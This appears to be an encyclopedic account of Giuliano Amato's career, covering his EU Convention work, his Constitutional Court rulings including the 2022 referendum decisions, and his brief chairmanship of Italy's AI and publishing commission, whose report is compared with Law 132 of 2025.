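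Eurosceptics feared a step towards a European state. The group answered that the change did not in itself move any power from the member states to the Union. A British minister likewise told peers that it need not mean a huge extension of powers if the government negotiated the right safeguards (House of Lords, 2003). The group's answer was true of the six words but less so of the whole report. A clause in the existing rules on foreign policy and policing let a government say that an agreement would not bind it until it had completed its own constitutional procedures. A majority of the group wanted to delete that clause, arguing that an agreement made by the Union under its own powers should bind the Union at once. National parliaments could still instruct their ministers beforehand, but they would lose a later chance to object.

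### From fifteen instruments to six

Amato's other group began its report by writing that "there is nothing more complicated than simplification". The Union had 15 types of legal act, some with different names but much the same effect, and about thirty procedures for adopting them. The members were mainly concerned with democracy. According to the Convention européenne's *Rapport final du groupe de travail IX «Simplification»* (2002), people have to understand a system before they can criticise it, and acts with the same legal force should go through the same democratic procedure.

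They proposed six instruments. A "law" would apply directly in every country, as a regulation already did. A "framework law" would replace the directive, setting a result and leaving each country to choose how to reach it. Decisions would be binding but not legislative, while recommendations and opinions would not be binding. The name "regulation" would move to the more technical acts made under a law. Jean-Louis Bourlanges, a French member of the European Parliament whose own work the group had studied, told Spinant (2002), of the newspaper European Voice, that the old names had been a way of hiding what the acts really were.

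The more important change was a new level between legislation and its execution. Until then Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, could either settle every technical detail themselves or leave it to the Commission as a matter of execution, under the supervision of the member states. Under the group's plan they would decide the essential points and could delegate the rest to the Commission, even allowing it to amend secondary parts of the law. They could, for example, set the safety standard for a product and let the Commission update the list of banned substances. Because the Commission would be using Parliament and the Council's own power, the group suggested that they keep control through a right to revoke the delegation, a waiting period in which either could object before an act took effect, and an expiry date on the delegation.

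The group wanted codecision, in which Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text, to become the normal way to pass a law. The Council would always decide by qualified majority under this procedure, so no single government would have a veto. The group allowed exceptions for politically sensitive fields, where governments most wanted to keep their vetoes. When Amato presented the plan in December 2002, the Convention welcomed it but remained divided over majority voting and the budget, according to the title of Agence Europe's *Convention Members welcome recommendations on simplification* (2002).

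### Rejection, the Amato Group and Lisbon

The governments revised the Convention's draft and signed it in Rome in October 2004 as the Treaty establishing a Constitution for Europe. It needed every member state's approval, but on 29 May 2005 almost 55 per cent of French voters rejected it, and three days later about 62 per cent of Dutch voters did the same. Many were voting on their own governments, on enlargement or on the economy, so the results are weak evidence of what voters thought about legal personality or delegated acts. Both countries were founding members of the Community, and the treaty could not go ahead without them.

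In September 2006 Amato, by then interior minister, brought together 16 European politicians to look for a way out of the deadlock over the constitution. They called themselves the Action Committee for European Democracy, though most people called them the Amato Group. The members included Dehaene and two serving commissioners. In June 2007 they published a treaty of 70 articles and about 12,800 words, compared with the constitution's 448 articles and 63,000 words. They kept the constitution's main institutional changes and left the detailed rules on each policy in the old Community treaty, which they proposed to amend separately. The new treaty was shorter partly because those rules were kept elsewhere, but a citizen could have read the central text in about an hour.

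Later that month the governments chose another method. They abandoned the word "constitution" and wrote most of its contents into the existing treaties as amendments. The Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in December 2007, came into force two years later. This is how the main points compare:

| | Constitution (2004) | Lisbon Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personality | One for the Union, in place of the Community's | The same, in the same words |
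| Main treaties | One | Two |
| Pillars | Abolished | Abolished, but foreign policy keeps separate rules |
| Names of acts | Laws and framework laws | Regulations and directives, as before |
| Delegated acts | Yes | Yes |
| Codecision | The normal procedure | The normal procedure |
| Charter of Fundamental Rights | Inside the treaty | A separate text with the same legal force |

Most of Amato's legal design survived, but governments dropped the readable names and the single text, which his group had seen as the purpose of its work. The national escape clause on foreign policy agreements was also dropped.

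Amato made fun of this in London in July 2007, at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. The leaders, he said, had "decided that the document should be unreadable", because then it could not be a constitution, and a British prime minister could present it to parliament as a typical Brussels treaty that needed no referendum. Opponents of the treaty have quoted the remark ever since as a confession, although he was criticising the governments' choice. Still, if the contents were largely the same, French and Dutch voters who had rejected them in 2005 could fairly ask why their parliaments ratified Lisbon without another referendum.

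### On the Constitutional Court

President Giorgio Napolitano named Amato to the Constitutional Court on 12 September 2013, and he took his seat six days later. The Five Star Movement, a new party that campaigned against the old political class, attacked the choice because of his years working with Craxi.

The Court publishes no dissenting opinions, and the judge who presents a case usually drafts the judgment. Amato's judgments therefore reflect both his own reasoning and what a majority would accept. Judgment 221 of 2015 is a good example of his method. A court in Trento asked whether the law on changing one's registered sex was unconstitutional, because it required a change in "sexual characteristics" and so seemed to force people to have surgery. The Court upheld the law but rejected that reading. It reasoned that the law did not specify how the characteristics had to change and that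 the constitution protects health, so surgery was only one possible route, for those whose well-being required it. A judge would still have to verify that the transition had taken place.

Amato also drafted judgment 286 of 2016, on children's surnames. By an old rule, which no single article of the civil code spelled out, the children of a married couple took the father's name. In 2006 the Court had called the rule a relic of a patriarchal idea of the family but left parliament to replace it. Parliament had still not done so ten years later, when the Court decided the case of a couple in Genoa who wanted to give their son both names. The Court struck down the rule where it prevented parents who agreed from adding the mother's surname. The constitution allows limits on the equality of husband and wife only to protect the unity of the family, and the Court could not see how erasing the mother's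 name did that. It also held that a child's identity comes from both parents.

The father's surname still applied whenever parents did not agree, which gave fathers a stronger position in any discussion. In 2021, while considering the case of parents in Bolzano who wanted to use only the mother's surname, the Court decided to review this wider rule as well, in an order that Amato drafted. It ruled in April 2022, when Amato was its president, that children should receive both surnames, in the order their parents choose, unless the parents agree on one.

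Amato had received one vote for the presidency in September 2020, when his colleagues gave nine to Mario Morelli and five to Giancarlo Coraggio. Morelli made him vice-president, and Coraggio, who took over that December, kept him in the post. The judges tend to elect one of their longest-serving colleagues, so presidencies are often short. Amato's lasted from 29 January to 18 September 2022, when his nine years as a judge ended.

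### The referendum rulings of February 2022

Within three weeks of his election the Court had to decide whether eight proposed referendums could go ahead. Under article 75 of the constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can ask for a vote on repealing a law or part of one. Because voters can only delete words, promoters often choose cuts that give the remaining text a new meaning.

The constitution rules out referendums on taxes and budgets, amnesties, and laws that ratify treaties. Since 1978 the Court has added other conditions. A question must be clear and deal with a single matter, so that voters can give one answer. It must not use deletions to create a rule that parliament never made. It must not put Italy in breach of its international obligations, or remove a law without which a constitutional right would have no protection. A few days before the hearings, Amato said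 that the judges should not look for "a hair in the egg", an Italian expression for nit-picking, as an excuse to throw questions out.

The Court admitted five referendum questions, all on justice: the ban from office for convicted politicians, pre-trial detention, moves between the jobs of judge and prosecutor, the evaluation of magistrates, and the nomination of candidates for the magistrates' governing council. It refused three, including one that would have let people sue judges and prosecutors directly, rather than the state, for their errors. The Court held that this would create a new kind of liability rather than just repeal existing law.

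The question on euthanasia, which had more than 1.2 million signatures, concerned article 579 of the criminal code, which punishes killing a person with their consent by six to fifteen years in prison. The promoters wanted to delete parts of the article so that such a killing would remain a crime only if the victim was under 18, was mentally ill or impaired, or had consented because of threats, pressure or deceit. The remaining text did not require the victim to be seriously ill, so the Court reasoned that anyone could have lawfully killed a healthy adult who asked to die, for any reason and by any method. Parliament could replace article 579 with a milder law, but a referendum could not remove the minimum protection for life.

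The promoters of the cannabis referendum wanted to delete the verb "cultivates" from the drugs law. That verb is in a list of forbidden activities in a paragraph on hard drugs, and a later paragraph applies the same list to cannabis with lower penalties. The Court said the deletion would also have legalised growing opium poppies and coca, contrary to international drug conventions. It added that other bans on cultivation in the law would have stayed in force, so voters would not have got what the campaign promised.

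Amato explained the decisions at a press conference on 16 February, before the Court had published its reasons. He said the word "euthanasia" had misled people, because the question was about killing anyone who consented. He said parliament should deal with the suffering of the terminally ill, and that it had hurt him and his colleagues to read that they did not know what suffering was. He also insisted that the cannabis question was about drugs in general.

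Marco Cappato, who led the euthanasia campaign and also supported the cannabis one, accused Amato of making a political speech and of misreading the drugs law. The promoters said they had to delete the verb where it appeared because the paragraph on cannabis only referred back to it. They added that producing, extracting and refining hard drugs would have remained crimes, so growing poppies would have been of little use to a dealer. On euthanasia, they argued that Italian courts accept only clear and lasting consent, and that the exceptions would have protected vulnerable people. Some constitutional lawyers also objected that the Court was reviewing a law that did not yet exist, when it could have waited for a real case to test the law as the referendum left it.

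On euthanasia the Court had the stronger textual argument, because even a careful definition of consent does not limit the rule to the sick. The cannabis ruling is harder to defend by Amato's own standard. The promoters could not delete the verb for one plant alone, so on the Court's reasoning no referendum could have legalised cannabis growing that way. Holding a press conference made the decisions easier to follow, but it was also a risk, because it made the president of a court that communicates through its judgments a party to a public quarrel.

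Italians voted on the five admitted questions on 12 June 2022. Turnout was about 21 per cent, far short of the majority needed for a valid result.

### The electoral law of 2026

Amato still comments on the Court's work. In the autumn of 2026 Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's right-wing majority passed a new electoral law. It allocates seats in proportion to votes but gives extra seats to a list or coalition that wins more than 42 per cent, according to *Legge elettorale, tutti i dubbi di costituzionalità* (2026), Radio Radicale's interview with the constitutional lawyer Giovanna De Minico about the version then before the Senate. De Minico considers such a bonus unconstitutional at any threshold because it takes seats from parties that earned them. She also fears that the winners could come close to three-fifths of the seats in parliament and so choose the President of the Republic and some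 of the Constitutional Court's judges.

At a festival held by the newspaper Il Foglio that October, Amato said that many of his fellow constitutional lawyers were playing the old game of the Communist Party, "everything I don't like is unconstitutional". He called the objection to the bonus in the Senate "nonsense". Il Giornale, which supports the government, presented this in *Consulta, l'opposizione spera* (2026) as Amato mocking his own side. The article also reports, though its headline does not, that Amato thought the Court might well censure the increase from 1,500 to 6,000 in the number of signatures a party needs in each constituency to stand.

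His view of the bonus fits the Court's past rulings, in which he took part. In 2014 the judges struck down a bonus that had no minimum threshold, and in 2017 they accepted one for parties that reached 40 per cent. But the 2017 case concerned only the Chamber. The constitution says that the Senate is elected "on a regional basis", and opponents can argue that a national bonus distorts that basis. Whatever their motives, this legal argument needs more than a one-word answer. His concern about signatures is consistent with his old belief that voters must be able to dismiss a government, which is harder if new parties cannot get onto the ballot.

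The Court's president, Giovanni Amoroso, said in October that it could halve the usual time for a ruling, though Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Legge elettorale, il presidente della Consulta* (2026) noted that even this would leave little time if Italy voted in the spring. In late November the Court had still not ruled. The Senate's speaker, Ignazio La Russa, warned that it would be "undue help to the left" if the judges stopped coalitions from naming their candidate for prime minister (Modica, *Legge elettorale, La Russa*, 2026).

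## How Amato came to chair the AI commission, and why he resigned

### Law and conscience

In May 2023, five months before his appointment, Amato set out his views on AI in the preface to *Intelligenza artificiale*, a short book by the Scientific Council of the Cortile dei Gentili. The council, of which he was a member, is a panel of scholars, both believers and non-believers, attached to a Vatican-linked foundation. The book came out a few weeks after Italy's privacy regulator lifted its block on ChatGPT. On 22 May, La Stampa published an extract from the preface under the title *La scienza non giochi a fare Dio* ("Science should not play God").

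Amato wrote that the book's authors all welcomed what AI could contribute and all wanted limits on it. He thought the law had to set some of these limits. It should establish where AI may replace people as well as help them, for instance in searching for precedents in medicine and law, or in carrying out complex operations quickly. It should also establish where a human must always make the final decision, such as whether to use weapons in war or convict a defendant. But he argued that only researchers' own conscience could stop them from "playing God", which he believed had already begun. By this he meant trying to extend human abilities without limit, well beyond preventing hereditary disease, and trying to give AI emotions, feelings and thoughts about the future.

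He did not explain why the law could not bind researchers too. Perhaps he thought legislators can see how a court or an army uses a machine but cannot foresee what a laboratory will build. Relying on conscience is a problem because many AI researchers work for competing companies, and a researcher who stops on principle can expect a rival to carry on.

The EU chose to bind developers by law when it adopted the AI Act in June 2024. Companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, must publish a summary of the content they used for training and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Two committees of the European Parliament had already voted for duties on such developers on 11 May 2023, eleven days before La Stampa ran the extract from Amato's preface.

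Amato's division works better for pure research. The AI Act exempts models that exist only for scientific research, and it does not forbid attempts to give a machine feelings. However, the law had already restricted human enhancement, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bans eugenic practices and reproductive cloning. The AI Act also excludes military uses, so it does not cover one of the two cases in which Amato most wanted the law to require a human decision.

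Amato was relaxed about some things that worried many people in 2023. If law and conscience both did their part, he wrote, people could trust AI and need not worry if they couldn't tell Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony from a version that a computer had partly completed. Teachers could learn to tell whether a student or ChatGPT had written a paper by talking to the student. That may work in a seminar, but newspaper readers cannot question the author, and the commission faced a similar problem.

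### The appointment

Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing in Giorgia Meloni's government, set up the AI commission in October 2023. He belonged to Forza Italia, the centre-right party of the late Silvio Berlusconi and a junior partner in Meloni's coalition. Quotidiano di Ragusa (2023) reported that in March he had complained that online platforms took advertising from traditional media while escaping national laws, and had named AI as one of the next areas to regulate.

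The commission was advisory. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi* (2024) quotes the two subjects Barachini gave it. One was copyright, on which its observations might become the basis of a bill. The other was the originality of journalists' work and the editorial responsibility of those who publish it. According to Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *AI and media*, the members were to start on 24 October by hearing the main interested parties, and then draft a report for the government. The members, ten according to press accounts, included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who taught the ethics of technology and had written the chapter on the history of AI in the Cortile dei Gentili book; the law professor Giusella Finocchiaro; and the director of a computing institute at Italy's National Research Council.

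Barachini's reasons for choosing Amato have to be inferred. nss magazine's *We need young people, not old people, to regulate AI* suggested that the appointment was partly meant to reassure professions worried about their work. That is plausible, since publishers and journalists were asking for legal protection and Amato was among the best-known lawyers in Italy. He had also run the competition authority, and the power of large platforms over newspapers is partly a competition problem.

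Meloni had not known about the appointment and was "irritated" by it, according to Fox News, which cited The Telegraph. Relations between her party, Brothers of Italy, and Forza Italia were already strained by allegations that Forza Italia was involved in a television scandal about her partner. The undersecretary responsible apologised for a "communication mix-up". Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, said he shared Meloni's misgivings and found it "curious" to put a constitutional lawyer in charge of AI. Appointing a former centre-left prime minister to a body in Meloni's own office without telling her was careless, at the least.

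Foreign reports often made the post sound bigger than it was. Fox News described Amato as head of the country's AI initiatives and seems to have attributed the apology to Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, although Barachini had made the appointment. Butti had a separate committee in the department for digital transformation to help write Italy's national AI strategy. The government's digital agency, AgID (2023), listed thirteen members under Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science. Butti came from Meloni's party, and L'Indipendente saw a quiet contest between the two governing parties before the European elections of 2024. Benanti, however, sat on both Butti's committee and Amato's commission.

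### Was he the right person?

Amato was 85, and much of the criticism was about his age. Emma Pavanelli, an opposition member of parliament, spoke of a "dinosaur-ocracy". La Stampa, which had printed his views on algorithms five months earlier, wondered whether he knew what an algorithm was or could look it up on Google. Nss magazine argued that a man his age could not really understand the technology.

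Age alone is a poor argument against Amato's appointment, but there were better ones. He had no technical training, and his preface deals more with principles than with how the systems work. Nss magazine also complained that the commission had no members under forty and no entrepreneurs with direct experience of the market. It quoted Davide Carboni, a technology company founder, who took the choice as proof that the government noticed only the risks of AI and wanted to slow innovation to protect the status quo. Replacing Amato would not have answered Carboni's objection, since it applies to the whole commission and to Barachini's mandate, which was mostly about protection.

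The same hostile article contained the best defence of Amato. Its author described the chair as a master of ceremonies, who would set the agenda while the experts asked the questions, and predicted that the commission would at most write up its hearings and say "as usual" that Italy needed a regulator. If so, the chair needed to run meetings, get specialists to agree and judge which proposals could become law. Amato had done all three at the European Convention. But this defence also makes the post a minor one, and so doesn't explain why Barachini took such a political risk to fill it with a famous name.

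The commission spent Amato's brief time as chair holding hearings. It heard the newspaper publishers' federation first, on 7 November, followed by the journalists' union, the professional body that registers journalists, Google, Meta and a journalist named Fontanarosa. It heard Microsoft last, in January, probably after Amato had resigned. The publishers complained that developers trained their systems on protected articles from the web, and that chatbots then tended to reproduce parts of those articles in their answers. But they also saw advantages, such as adapting an article automatically for different platforms.

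### The quarrel with Meloni

On 1 January 2024 La Repubblica published an interview in which Amato warned that Italian democracy was at risk and that the country could follow Poland and Hungary, where governments had taken control of the constitutional courts. Italy's parliament already had one vacancy to fill on the Constitutional Court, and three more of the judges it had elected would finish their terms that December.

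Meloni answered at her press conference on 4 January. La Voce di New York (2024) reports that she called it wrong to speak of a danger to democracy just because her side would soon help to choose judges, and said that the world in which "the left has more rights than others" no longer existed. According to L'Indipendente, she said of Amato's appointment to the AI commission that people presumably knew it was "not my initiative". In her opening remarks, which the government published as *President Meloni's press conference* (2024), she had told the journalists that theirs was one of the professions AI might put at risk, and promised to make AI a priority of Italy's G7 presidency.

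Amato resigned the next day. He told Corriere della Sera that Meloni had not understood what he said about the Court. L'Indipendente, summarising the same interview, attributed his resignation to frustration at her criticism rather than to any technical matter. His position had become awkward because the commission belonged to the prime minister's office, and Meloni had just said publicly that she had not wanted him there. She had not asked him to leave, and he could have carried on under Barachini, who had chosen him, but he had little to gain by staying to prepare a report for a prime minister who had disowned him.

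Later events support Meloni's side of the argument about the Court, though not entirely. Parliament elects a constitutional judge by a two-thirds majority of its members, or three-fifths from the fourth ballot on, and Meloni's coalition was a few votes short of even the lower threshold. In October 2024 the coalition tried to elect its own candidate and failed. In February 2025 it agreed with the opposition on four names. So the appointments didn't go as they had in Warsaw or Budapest, but the coalition had first tried to elect a judge without the opposition, and could have done so with a slightly larger majority.

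The dispute was not about AI, and neither Amato nor Meloni criticised the commission's work. Amato has since spoken mainly on constitutional subjects. In September 2025 he gave the closing address at a conference of comparative lawyers in Padua, where technology was one of several themes, according to Radio Radicale's *Il costituzionalismo, oggi (seconda e ultima giornata)* (2025).

### Benanti's report

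Barachini named Benanti the new chair within hours of the resignation. ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) described Benanti as the only Italian on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He also advised Pope Francis on the subject. Barachini said he had seen Benanti's competence and balance during the commission's first months, and Anagnia (2024) quotes him as hoping to have a first report for the prime minister soon.

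On 18 January Benanti described the work so far to the parliamentary committee that oversees RAI, the public broadcaster. He began with the possibility of newsrooms without journalists, according to the official transcript, Commissione parlamentare Vigilanza Rai's *Audizione del Presidente del Comitato per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). He argued that a democracy needs journalists and that only publishers who make money can employ them. The New York Times had just sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and he thought the newspaper objected less to the machine reading its articles than to losing visitors to its website and the income they would have brought. He also noted that the big technology companies select and distribute news but do not legally count as publishers.

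The Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione finished its report, *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, early in 2024. Its main proposal on copyright was to require by law that AI developers, and others in the supply chain, keep an up-to-date register of the protected news content they use for training. European law already lets publishers refuse such use, but they cannot easily tell whether a developer has complied. The summary required by the AI Act is too general for this, because a developer can satisfy it by naming its main collections of data and describing the rest. With a register, publishers could look for their own articles. The commission hoped that publishers would sell licences rather than withdraw en masse, because mass withdrawal would make the models worse.

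The AI Act limits the detail in its summaries partly to protect trade secrets, and developers could object to a register on the same grounds. Italy would also find it hard to enforce a register alone against companies that train their models abroad. The commission accepted that the duty would have to take account of what was technically possible, and it left open how often developers would have to update the list.

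Its second main idea was to time-stamp news. Journalists would sign their work digitally, and a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to falsify, would store proof of the date and origin for readers to check. The Italian news agency ANSA had already tried such a system, and the commission had its own report time-stamped by a group at Milan's Polytechnic. Time-stamping would help to expose a fake article that carried a real newspaper's name. But the commission also wanted the mark to distinguish human work from AI output, and it can't do that by itself, because a journalist can sign a text that a chatbot wrote. Benanti compared the idea to the padlock that web browsers display. The padlock has a similar limit, since it shows that a connection is secure, but a dishonest website can have one too.

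Finally, the commission urged the government to designate a national AI authority or agency without waiting for the AI Act to come into force. Spain had already created one. The commission wanted the body to have staff with a strong grounding in the "hard sciences" and to be able to coordinate all the other regulators whose work touched on AI.

### What reached the 2025 law

The government presented an AI bill to the Senate in May 2024. Barachini told Adnkronos that year that his commission's "extremely substantial" report had gone into the bill, and he mentioned copyright, transparency about AI-made content and a new crime of spreading deepfakes. Parliament amended the bill over more than a year. The Senate held its final debate on 17 September 2025, and the bill became Law 132 six days later.

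| Subject | The commission's proposal | Law 132 of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on protected work | A register of the news content used | No register; existing rules on data mining, with the right to refuse, apply to AI |
| Origin of news | Digital signatures and time-stamps | No such system |
| Manipulated content | Protective policies by platforms, especially before elections | A crime of spreading harmful deepfakes, with one to five years in prison |
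| Supervision | A national authority or agency, at once | Two existing agencies share the task |

The law therefore took up several of the commission's concerns but few of its methods. The gap is clearest in copyright. The law confirms that publishers may refuse to let developers use their work and adds penalties for developers who ignore a refusal, but without the register publishers still have trouble finding out which developers have done so. The law also makes spreading deepfakes a crime, which goes further than anything the commission had asked of the platforms.

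One article is closer to Amato's preface than to the report. When courts use AI, it reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and ruling on the case. Amato had asked for a human decision in criminal trials, and the article requires one in all cases. Many other lawyers wanted the same rule, so the similarity isn't evidence that he inspired it.

The government chose AgID and the national cybersecurity agency as supervisors. Critics objected that both are too close to the government, while the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially. A further decree had to define their detailed powers, and the government did not send the draft, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), to parliament until 3 July 2026. At the end of July, a Chamber committee postponed its opinion on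 the draft. According to Il Foglio (2026), a Forza Italia member had included concerns about facial recognition in the text, which annoyed Meloni's party.
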